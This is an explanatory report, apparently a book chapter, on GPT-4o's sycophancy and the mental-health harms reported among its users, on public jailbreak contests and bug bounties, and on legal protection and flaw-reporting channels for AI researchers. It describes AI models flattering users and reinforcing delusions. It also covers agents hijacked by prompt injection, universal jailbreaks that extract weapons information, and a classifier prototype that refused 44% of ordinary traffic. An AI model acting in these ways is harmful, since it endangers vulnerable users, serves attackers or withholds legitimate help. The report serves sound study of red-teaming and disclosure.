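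Rare harms are also hard to detect in average ratings. OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, equivalent to about 560,000 people. A trial with 100,000 users would include about 70 of them. Even if the new version harmed all 70, the average rating would hardly change, and some of them might rate it highly. Harm that builds up over weeks is equally hard to detect from ratings of single answers. In research that OpenAI carried out with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including a month-long study of 981 people, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This correlation may exist because unhappy people use the chatbot more, but ratings of single answers would not have revealed it.

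Structured reports would let investigators connect such cases, but journalists have done much of this work. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The total is a minimum, since it includes only people whom reporters could find, and it cannot show how many would have fallen ill anyway. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database have the same weakness because they rely heavily on news reports, and their totals rise with press interest as well as with harm. A developer could do better by combining users' reports with its own logs, which record the model version and the whole conversation. Users have less established reporting procedures than security researchers do, and a person in the middle of a delusion is unlikely to file a report at all.

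### What OpenAI changed

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour or personality problems block a release, even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before launch, and promised to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. Some of these promises are hard to check from outside. For example, if managers hold back a model because expert testers dislike it, the public may never know the model existed.

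OpenAI did introduce tests for sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that the default GPT-5 model scored 0.052 for sycophancy in offline tests, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early trials with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, and *GPT-5s Are Alive* objects that a model trained against detectable flattery may learn to flatter less detectably. The essay still counts the reduction as a large short-term improvement. OpenAI's figures cannot rule out this problem, because its tests could also miss subtler flattery.

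Common Sense Media, a group concerned with children and technology, worked with Stanford psychiatrists on an independent comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4o. They found that GPT-5 was better at recognising mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns over a long conversation. In October, OpenAI reported in its *Addendum to the GPT-5 system card* that, with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, it had reduced by 65–80% the answers that fell short of its own standards.

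Many users disliked GPT-5, the safer model. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), they complained that it had forgotten their rapport and could not follow the private language they had developed with GPT-4o. OpenAI quickly brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. It also made GPT-5 warmer and, in a notice quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, told users that internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy. Users' complaints thus led OpenAI to restore a sycophantic model in August, four months after they had led it to withdraw one. Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*, reports that GPT-4o still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model when the company withdrew it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

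OpenAI also remained under commercial pressure. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that sycophancy remains common across the industry, particularly on personal subjects. Anthropic ran an automatic classifier on conversations in which people had asked its model Claude for personal guidance. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to results quoted by Willison. Stanford researchers tracked known weaknesses of language models and found that nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them. Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё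 больше* that sycophancy was one of three weaknesses that had grown worse.

Courts may soon examine how much OpenAI knew. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued the company in their own state courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect, that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", and that it will keep working with experts on further safeguards. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September, and the company also faces dozens of private suits. The suits do not prove the allegations, but plaintiffs can ask a court to order the release of internal test results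 and messages that users could not have seen.

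## Public attack challenges and bug bounties

AI developers invite outsiders to attack their models through challenges and bug bounties. A challenge is a contest with a closing date, in which people compete for points or prizes. A bug bounty is a longer-running offer to pay anyone who reports a qualifying flaw. Software companies paid bounties for security flaws long before chatbots existed, and AI developers have extended the idea to faults in how a model behaves.

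### How the rules work

The organiser first decides which products and flaws are in scope. In its public Safety Bug Bounty, OpenAI (2026) pays for ways to hijack a user's AI agent so that it leaks private information. It does not pay for making a model swear or repeat facts anyone could find with a search engine.

Most public challenges are open to almost anyone, but bounties on dangerous subjects are selective. When Anthropic opened a private bounty on its protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, 800 people applied and the company invited 405. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company chose them for their experience, availability and ethical judgement. Participants in such programmes usually have to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

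Developers mostly reserve large prizes for universal jailbreaks, which get detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a field. Sharma and colleagues reason that amateurs trying to make a weapon would need help with many steps and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one, so an attack that works only occasionally would be little use to them. They counted an answer as a success if it scored at least half as well for relevant detail as answers from an unprotected, helpful-only version of the model.

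Contests use software for most of the judging because there are too many entries for people to read, and entrants learn to tailor their entries to it. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports had mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading. Some contests therefore allow appeals to human experts.

Bounties often pay on a sliding scale, with smaller rewards for partial success. The developer has to reproduce a flaw before fixing it, and reproducing it is harder with a language model than with ordinary software because the same input can produce different results. OpenAI's safety bounty requires a hijacking attack to work at least half the time.

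### DEF CON, August 2023

DEF CON is an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas. In 2023 its AI Village and two nonprofits, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence, invited visitors to attack models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reports 2,244 participants, an average of about 74 messages each. *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), written for the White House science office, describes it as the first public red-teaming event for large language models.

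The organisers set out the tasks for conference visitors on a Jeopardy-style board. KQED reported that entrants earned 20 points for getting a model to defame a celebrity or make a false claim about a historical political figure, and 50 for getting it to show bias against a group of people. Austin Carson of SeedAI argued that people from different backgrounds think and phrase things differently, so a wide public would try things that a company's staff would not.

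The event had more effect on policy discussion than on any particular model. *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* (Crouse, 2023) reports that the organisers shared the results with the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus. A public report followed in 2024. CyberScoop concluded that the contest had exposed wide gaps in the models' protections and shown how hard it would be to build a red-teaming industry.

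Awarding points for single bad answers encourages people to collect them. For a successor event, the AI Village instead asked entrants to find flaws missing from the model card, the document that describes what a model should and should not do. The winner recounts this change in *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Reporting such a flaw gives the developer a specific claim to correct.

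### Anthropic's classifiers, February 2025

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are separate models that screen Claude's inputs and outputs. The company trains them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. In the two-month private bounty, an entrant could earn up to $15,000 by getting Claude to answer ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 active participants spent about 4,720 hours trying, with a plausible range of roughly 3,200 to 7,400. None of the 113 reports that participants submitted contained answers to all ten questions, even at half the unprotected model's detail. At full detail, no report contained answers to more than five.

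However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which made attacks easier to resist. Anthropic's improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but the private testers had not attacked it.

One report that at first looked like a universal jailbreak exposed a fault outside the classifiers. A mistake in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the filter had flagged an answer. A laboratory test of the classifiers alone would have missed this.

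From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to get a protected version of Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part, spending about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody succeeded on all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close.

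Anthropic's automatic grader also had faults. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for one question. The company estimated that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of all results, and regraded the work of two people who had been stuck on the final question.

Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged during the week so that everyone attacked the same system. It then offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated version before deployment, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. By January 2026 the company had redesigned the system. Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that in more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody got the new system to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary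 traffic. The testers included people recruited through the bounty company HackerOne, the British and American government institutes, and FAR.AI. Nearly all of this information comes from Anthropic, though the company reported its defeat as well as its successes.

### Gray Swan and the UK institute, spring 2025

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, ran a much larger contest with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The targets were AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks such as shopping or looking up medical records. Entrants had to make the agents break their rules in 44 simulated settings, without knowing which company's model they were attacking. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, some of them unreleased. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model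 failed repeatedly.

That is a success rate of about 3.4% per attempt. The paper's average is 12.7% because it divides successes by user sessions instead of attempts. Success rates from different contests are comparable only if the organisers counted the same things.

Gray Swan also set aside $10,000 for people who caught models refusing harmless requests. This was sensible, since a model that refused everything would score best in a contest that rewarded only successful attacks. Another $5,000 went to newcomers, and the ten entrants with the most successes were offered fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan or the UK institute.

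After the contest, the organisers turned 4,700 of the attacks into a private benchmark and ran it on 19 models. Most agents broke their rules in nearly all the settings within 10 to 100 tries. Attacks developed on one model often worked on others, including models that were not in the contest. A customer who uses two companies' models to check each other may therefore get less protection than expected.

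*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, smaller Gray Swan contest, limited to attacks hidden in material that an agent reads, such as emails or web pages. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, and at least one succeeded against each of the 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models, and gave the full set to the British and American institutes.

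Newer models may resist attacks better. When the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. But some of those attacks had been designed on the older model, which makes the newer one look better. Nobody has shown how much of any improvement came from the contest data.

| | DEF CON, 2023 | Anthropic's private bounty | Anthropic's public challenge, 2025 | Gray Swan and the UK institute, 2025 |
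|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,244 | 183 active, from 405 invited | 339 | Almost 2,000 |
| Effort | More than 165,000 messages | About 4,720 hours | About 3,700 hours, more than 300,000 chats | About 1.8 million attempts |
| Target | Chatbots from eight developers | One model with a very strict filter | One model with a filter for chemical weapons | Agents built on 22 models |
| Successes | Scored in points | No universal jailbreak | Four entrants passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak | More than 62,000 |
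| Money for entrants | Not a cash-per-flaw scheme | $95,000 | $55,000 | $171,800 |
| What followed | A public report and a redesigned contest | A filter that refused far less | More bounties and a new design | A private benchmark and regular contests |

The DEF CON event suited a broad search for faults, while Anthropic's challenge tested one claim about one defence. Gray Swan's contest was the best of the three for comparing models, because many people attacked all of them under the same rules without knowing the models' names.

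### Programmes open in 2026

| Programme | What it rewards | Highest reward | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty | New universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats | $35,000 | By application, with a non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI's Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | $50,000 | By application, with a non-disclosure agreement |
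| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of company information, evasion of account controls | $7,500 at launch | Public |
| OpenAI's security bounty | Software vulnerabilities in products such as ChatGPT | $172,000, including bonuses | Independent researchers |
| Gray Swan's autumn contest, which ended in November | Attacks hidden in material that agents read | $300,000 shared between winners | Public |

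OpenAI's biological bounty began as a series of short campaigns. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer ten questions, and $10,000 for the first team to do so with several prompts. The April 2026 version, for GPT-5.5, had five questions. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the main reward to $50,000.

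Bounties still tend to pay less for safety flaws than for security flaws. Quinn reported a maximum of $7,500 for the Safety Bug Bounty when it opened in March. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the security bounty pays up to $30,000 for an ordinary critical flaw and far more for an exceptional one. A researcher who could look for either would therefore have a financial reason to choose security.

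Gray Swan's contests have become a regular part of model development. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, and Beam's developer, Reflection AI, entered its new model in the autumn contest. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind also sponsored that contest. The rules require a person to direct each AI agent under test, and Gray Swan bans anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't. The company also runs private contests for developers, sometimes on models without safeguards, and vets the participants.

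### What a failure to break a system shows

One successful attack proves that a system can be broken. Failed attacks put a limit on how easy it is to break, and the limit is often looser than people expect. Suppose that every attempt has the same unknown probability p of success, and that attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on p, set that chance equal to 5%:

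(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 failed attempts, the upper bound on the success rate is about 3/3,000, or 0.1% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The true rate might be much lower, or even zero, but testers cannot establish that from 3,000 failures. They would need about 298,000 failures in a row to lower the upper bound on the same attacker's chance of success to 1%.

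Anthropic's public challenge, which involved roughly 300,000 chats, shows how the formula can mislead. If the chats were spread evenly over the week, about 214,000 had taken place by the end of the fifth day, when nobody had yet passed every level. Treating each chat as an independent attempt would give an upper bound of about 0.0014% on the success rate per chat, or roughly one expected success in the remaining 86,000 chats, but four entrants succeeded. People had been learning from their failures, and the cash prizes that Anthropic announced on the third day may have drawn more effort.

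Attempts also depend on one another because the same person makes many of them. Someone with a poor idea may try a hundred versions of it, and they can all fail for the same reason. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled entrants had a disproportionate effect on their contest's results. Successes on some models also rose sharply midway through, possibly because entrants had found an effective attack and reused it.

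A more cautious calculation is based on the number of people rather than the number of attempts. All 183 active participants in Anthropic's private bounty failed to find a universal jailbreak. Even if they worked independently, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar people who would succeed with similar effort is about 1.6%. At that upper bound, the chance that at least one of 100 such attackers would succeed is about 80%. This is a worst case, but it makes the thousands of hours of testing sound less reassuring.

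Real attackers may also differ from entrants. Anthropic screened its private testers for ethical judgement, but a terrorist group would not screen its members this way, and a well-funded government could work for longer than any contest lasts. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their testers represent only some possible adversaries. They also note that testers could earn the full reward with answers half as detailed as the unprotected model's, so they had little reason to look for a stronger attack after reaching that level. Some criminals would earn more by keeping an attack secret than by claiming a prize.

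Kahn's interview with Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, suggests that the mix of entrants is changing too. The best performer in the company's original contests was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at persuading models. Attacks on agents need more technical skill, and Fredrikson says that fewer people are now both able and willing to make them. A model that survives a contest in 2026 may therefore have faced a narrower range of attackers than one tested in 2024.

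In other ways, contests make attacks easier than they would be in practice. Anthropic's grader told entrants whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker might have to test it in a laboratory. During the challenge, the company also left alone users who kept triggering the filter, though it could have investigated or blocked them. In Gray Swan's follow-up contest, entrants saw the agent's whole conversation before they wrote their attack. Because of these advantages, a successful attack in a contest can overstate the danger. But the advantages do not fully offset the ways contests understate it, because an expert attacker with a new idea may need none of them.

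### Pay, duplicates, scope and secrecy

Sloane and colleagues' complaint about unpaid work applies to these events. Anthropic offered no money for its public challenge until the third day. It eventually paid $55,000, or about $15 for each estimated hour of work, but all of it went to four of the 339 entrants. The private bounty was fairer because it paid for partial success, and it averaged about $20 an hour. Skilled consultants would have charged far more. Entrants choose to take part, and some gain a reputation or a job. Gray Swan now offers beginners' exercises, training certificates and a route into paid testing. But failed attempts give a developer useful evidence that its defence works, and winner-takes-all prizes leave the people who supply that evidence unpaid.

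Large contests also produce repetitive results. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies of attacks but could not remove every near-copy. One person had supplied all 63 attacks in the largest group of near-copies they found, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. These might all exploit a single weakness, so the number of successful attacks is a poor measure of how many separate problems a developer has to fix. Prizes based on the number of successes make the repetition worse. OpenAI's security bounty now pays a bonus for high-quality reports, since a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate the fault. The better contests also reward new kinds of flaw, as the redesigned DEF CON event did.

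The sponsor's choice of scope determines which faults outsiders have a reason to look for. Anthropic's bounty covers universal jailbreaks on biological threats, and OpenAI's lists mostly concern agents, accounts and secrets. Neither company lists flattery like GPT-4o's in April 2025, although OpenAI says it may consider other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear remedy. A narrow scope is reasonable when a company wants many people to test one severe risk. But if a company says that outsiders have tested its model for safety, readers need to know which faults it offered to pay for. Government involvement can widen the choice of what to test, as when the UK institute helped Gray Swan design scenarios.

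The confidentiality terms are the most serious restriction on public knowledge. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, participants may say the programme exists and that they belong to it, but without permission they may not reveal any jailbreak, even one Anthropic has fixed, or describe the questions, the safeguards or the models. Anthropic has sole discretion over whether to pay for a report, and it may use or publish participants' data indefinitely. If a participant thinks the company has wrongly rejected a report, the public may never hear about the dispute. A safe harbour would not by itself release participants from an agreement like this.

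There is good reason to keep a working jailbreak for biological weapons secret. Gray Swan's organisers also withheld most of their attacks, publishing only 95 that had worked on an open model and on none of the closed ones. But organisers can publish results without revealing the methods. For its February 2025 challenge, Anthropic published the number of entrants, the hours they spent, how many succeeded and the errors in its own grading. The permanent bounties could report the same figures every few months, along with the number of flaws fixed and how long each repair took. OpenAI already does something similar for ordinary software. Under its November 2025 policy, it assigns public reference numbers to technical security flaws that outsiders report and publishes a record of them (OpenAI, 2025).

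## Uninvited flaw reports and legal protection for researchers

Researchers who test a model without an invitation usually have no agreement with its developer except the terms of service, which often forbid the testing that safety research needs. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue or ban people who do such research in good faith. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which Longpre wrote with 33 others in 2025, extended the proposal and also called for a standard format for reporting flaws and a centre that would pass the reports to every company affected.

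### What researchers risk

A tester has to ask a chatbot for hate speech to find out whether it will write any, and the request itself breaks the usage policy. In 2024 the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited many methods researchers were using, including jailbreaks. A company could sue researchers or close their accounts, often without explanation or appeal.

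Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found through testing that its image generator plagiarised existing pictures. A suspended researcher could lose hundreds of dollars in fees, and blocks on bank cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account. Many researchers studied Meta's Llama models instead, because they could download them and had no account to lose. Longpre and colleagues also saw an incentive for researchers to investigate mild attacks when dangerous ones might matter more.

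Two American laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who enters a computer system without authorisation or goes beyond the access they were given. It is unclear how this applies to a cleverly worded prompt, but OpenAI alleged that the New York Times had hacked ChatGPT to build its copyright case against the company. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, and researchers worried that a court might treat a model's safeguards as such a lock.

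It is hard to tell how much research these risks have prevented. Longpre and colleagues relied on informal conversations with people who had gone ahead with their work, which they acknowledge leaves out anyone too worried to start. Their examples of legal threats come mostly from neighbouring fields. They cite, for instance, a report that more than 100 researchers stopped studying the social network X for fear that Elon Musk would sue them. For AI researchers, account bans are better documented than legal threats.

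### The proposed remedies

The 2024 proposal separates legal protection from account protection. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows its published rules. It would treat the research as authorised under computer-misuse law, waive any conflicting terms of service, and make the researcher's good faith known if someone else sued. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users or reading their data, and keep dangerous details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The authors considered it most important that the company not be the sole judge of good faith.

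The "technical safe harbour" would protect accounts. Universities or nonprofits could vouch for researchers and give them access keys, so that any misuse could be traced to the institution. Alternatively, the company could keep control of access but answer applications on time, explain its decisions, and restore an account if an appeal showed that the work was legitimate. Neither promise would protect a researcher from criminal prosecution. Generating certain illegal images can be a crime whatever the tester's purpose.

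*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises the larger group's additional proposal for a standard flaw report. The report would identify the system, the time of the test and the policy that the flaw violates, and explain how to reproduce the behaviour. Because a model's answers vary, it should also state how often the bad answer appears. Tags would help the recipient decide what to fix first.

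Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept safety problems as well as security flaws, extend legal protection to anyone who follows the rules, and let researchers report anonymously. Many companies offer only an email address, which gives an anonymous reporter no good way to answer questions while engineers work on a fix.

A Disclosure Coordination Center would then send each report to the developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies it concerned. It would set the delay before publication and consider requests for more time. It could also let recipients subscribe to tags, as *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also recommends. For example, Meta might subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3", and a government agency to those tagged as cybersecurity risks.

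The group has since built part of this system. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first compared 12 existing reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and public databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports. Each system required between 4 and about 20 answers, and filing with all 12 would require more than 100.

FLARE-AI, the group's own form, requires six answers and has room for about 30. Reporters first answer whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities and accepts no evidence, because possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, the form produces a file that the recipients' software can read and suggests recipients, and the reporter chooses among them.

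### One flaw by two routes

Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gets biological weapons advice from models made by five companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describe the reporting channels that existed in August 2026. The situation is slightly better than they suggest, because Anthropic also has a web form for universal jailbreaks of this kind, according to its *Public Vulnerability Reporting*.

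| Developer | Where the researcher can send the jailbreak | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its biological bounty, or the web form | The bounty requires acceptance and a non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI | Its biological bounty | Acceptance and a non-disclosure agreement |
| Google | Feedback buttons inside the product | No field for the method, and no promise to act |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | A general safety email address | No promise of a reply |
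| Meta | No dedicated channel | Its vulnerability programme excludes jailbreaks |

The researcher therefore has to report the flaw five separate times, and the companies may learn of it weeks apart or not at all. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper sent the SpaceXAI address evidence that a universal jailbreak had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. Joining one company's bounty might prevent a researcher from warning the others, because the agreements do not clearly allow it. The public either hears nothing or finds the jailbreak on social media, where attackers can read it before anyone has fixed it.

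Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that the researcher send one report to the centre, which would verify the sender's identity, grade the flaw on a common scale, and tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The developers would have a limited period to fix the flaw. The researcher could then publish a general account under their own name and collect a bounty funded by all the companies, but the dangerous prompts and answers would stay private. The centre would publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the repairs took.

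This route does not exist yet. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released FLARE-AI in July 2026 as a working demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Their paper, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026), estimates that a responsible researcher might need to tell a dozen organisations about one flaw, which could take a day or more of filling in forms. The demonstration already removes much of that typing, but developers can still ignore the reports.

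### How far software security is a guide

Software companies once resisted reports of security flaws too. Coordinated disclosure was a compromise that followed years of conflict. Under it, a researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes it once the company has had time to fix it. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has accepted reports since 1988. It tells the affected companies, negotiates how long to delay publication, and publishes an advisory once the fix is out, so that no company can suppress a finding indefinitely.

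Established programmes also protect researchers whose discoveries affect several firms. GitHub, which hosts software projects, shares details of a report with another company only after that company promises not to take legal action against the researcher, and it reveals the researcher's name only with written permission. AI developers could adopt both rules without solving any technical problem.

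Software repair practices are hard to apply to AI models. A software engineer can often correct a faulty line of code and confirm that the attack no longer works. A model developer can retrain the model or add a filter, but the same idea in different words may still succeed. Suppose a jailbreak worked in 30% of attempts, then failed 20 times in a row after the developer's fix. If the fix had no effect, the chance of this would be 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%, so the fix almost certainly reduced the success rate. But if the attack still worked 3% of the time, there would be a 54% chance of seeing 20 failures. The test also covers only the original wording, so other versions of the attack may still work.

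Google has given this difficulty as a reason not to run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks, arguing that jailbreaks need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Both may be right about different flaws. A 90-day limit works well if the developer can block the attack within that time, but if it can't, publishing the method would help attackers. With a general warning at the deadline, customers would at least know that the weakness remains.

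Flaws that several models share are also harder to handle than shared software bugs. When the same bug appears in many programs, they often contain the same piece of code, and a coordinator can look for other products that use it. Separately built models can share a weakness for reasons that nobody fully understands, so somebody has to test each one. Longpre and Appel add that companies build models into their products without always telling the public, which makes it hard to list everyone who needs a warning. These difficulties strengthen the case for a centre, but it would need permission to test other companies' models to do the job properly.

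People may also disagree about whether a behaviour is a flaw. FLARE-AI defines flaws to include anything that allows a violation of an "explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects, and acknowledges that deciding which effects are undesirable involves value judgements. For example, OpenAI treated GPT-4o's flattery as a fault, but many users wanted that model back.

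The severity of a jailbreak can depend on what other tools can do. Anthropic's draft severity scale includes the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a critical software flaw that became known in December 2021. Anthropic would have rated the jailbreak as serious then, but it would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. Severity judgements can have large consequences. The US government suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch in 2026, reportedly over a narrow jailbreak, while Anthropic maintained that the findings it had seen were harmless or minor. Companies usually grade reports about their own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert and publishing how often companies overrule the expert.

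The reporting system for flaws in model behaviour still has large gaps. For example, OpenAI has a system of public reference numbers for security flaws, but it excludes jailbreaks, policy bypasses and hallucinations, which OpenAI asks people to report through other channels.

### What worries developers

Developers fear that people with bad intentions will claim to be researchers. In *Trusted Access for Cyber*, its announcement of a programme for trusted security users, OpenAI notes that "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone repairing a system or someone planning to break into it. This fear is a weak objection to the legal safe harbour, which protects only people who can later justify what they did. It would not protect a criminal who used a jailbreak to hurt someone or never reported it.

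The objection carries more weight against protecting researchers' accounts, since a company may have to decide within minutes whether to block a suspicious user. Having universities vouch for researchers would help academics but not the self-taught researchers who do well in public contests. For them, a fast appeal is probably the best compromise. They might lose access for a few days, but the company could block a possible attacker while it investigated.

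AI-written reports are a newer problem. In the May 2026 rules for its security bounty, Anthropic reserves the right to close false or purely theoretical reports that came from automated scanners or AI, and requires every researcher to supply a working demonstration. A shared form could make the problem worse, because a worthless report that takes two hours to check would waste 24 hours of staff time if it went to 12 developers. A centre that tried to reproduce the flaw before forwarding the report would waste only two hours, but it would need its own skilled staff.

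A coordination centre could reasonably require everyone who reports flaws to follow Anthropic's own practice. When Anthropic reports flaws in other people's software, a human researcher has generally confirmed each one, and the company labels those that AI discovered, according to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. It also contacts a project before sending it a large number of findings.

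Researchers as well as companies worry about flaws being published before they are fixed, especially when a jailbreak reveals how to make a weapon. A central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI avoids this by not storing reports, but a body that manages deadlines has to keep some record of them. The usual remedy for early publication is a fixed delay, with details withheld afterwards if they remain dangerous. Developers need some way to ask for more time, but not a permanent veto over publication. OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy* allows the company to publish a flaw in another vendor's product if that vendor is unlikely to act or has not acted diligently, but participants in OpenAI's own biological bounty have no such right.

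Some companies may avoid reports because they fear legal liability. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a record of known risks could later help someone prove negligence, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this fear may explain why some reports go unanswered. They offer no direct evidence for this, and an overworked safety team would also fail to reply.

### Protection in late 2026

In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators. Protection has since improved, but only in some areas.

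OpenAI acted early, extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal. Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous. In a July 2024 version of its bounty rules, OpenAI promised protection for model behaviour research that followed its policy.

Anthropic has been more cautious. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, invites people to email jailbreaks but excludes adversarial testing of models from the flaws it covers, so it is unclear whether someone who emails a jailbreak has legal protection. The company will not sue researchers who, in its "sole determination", acted in good faith. It kept that wording in the May 2026 bounty rules, two years after Longpre and colleagues singled it out for criticism.

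Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 is much more open, although it pays nothing. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it at a time agreed with the company, and warn other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to government pressure after the suspension, and want the same terms for biological and chemical risks.

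In January, the bounty company HackerOne (2026) introduced the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard promise that any developer can adopt. A company that adopts it exempts good-faith AI research from conflicting terms, agrees not to sue or report the researcher, and will confirm the researcher's good faith on request if someone else sues. The research must aim to avoid harm and primarily serve safety or security. A researcher who demands payment before revealing a flaw may lose the protection.

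This is close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal, and it does not make the company the sole judge of good faith. However, it contains no explicit promise to keep a researcher's account open. It also covers only the systems of the company that adopts it, so a researcher who tests one jailbreak on five companies' models would need a separate promise from each.

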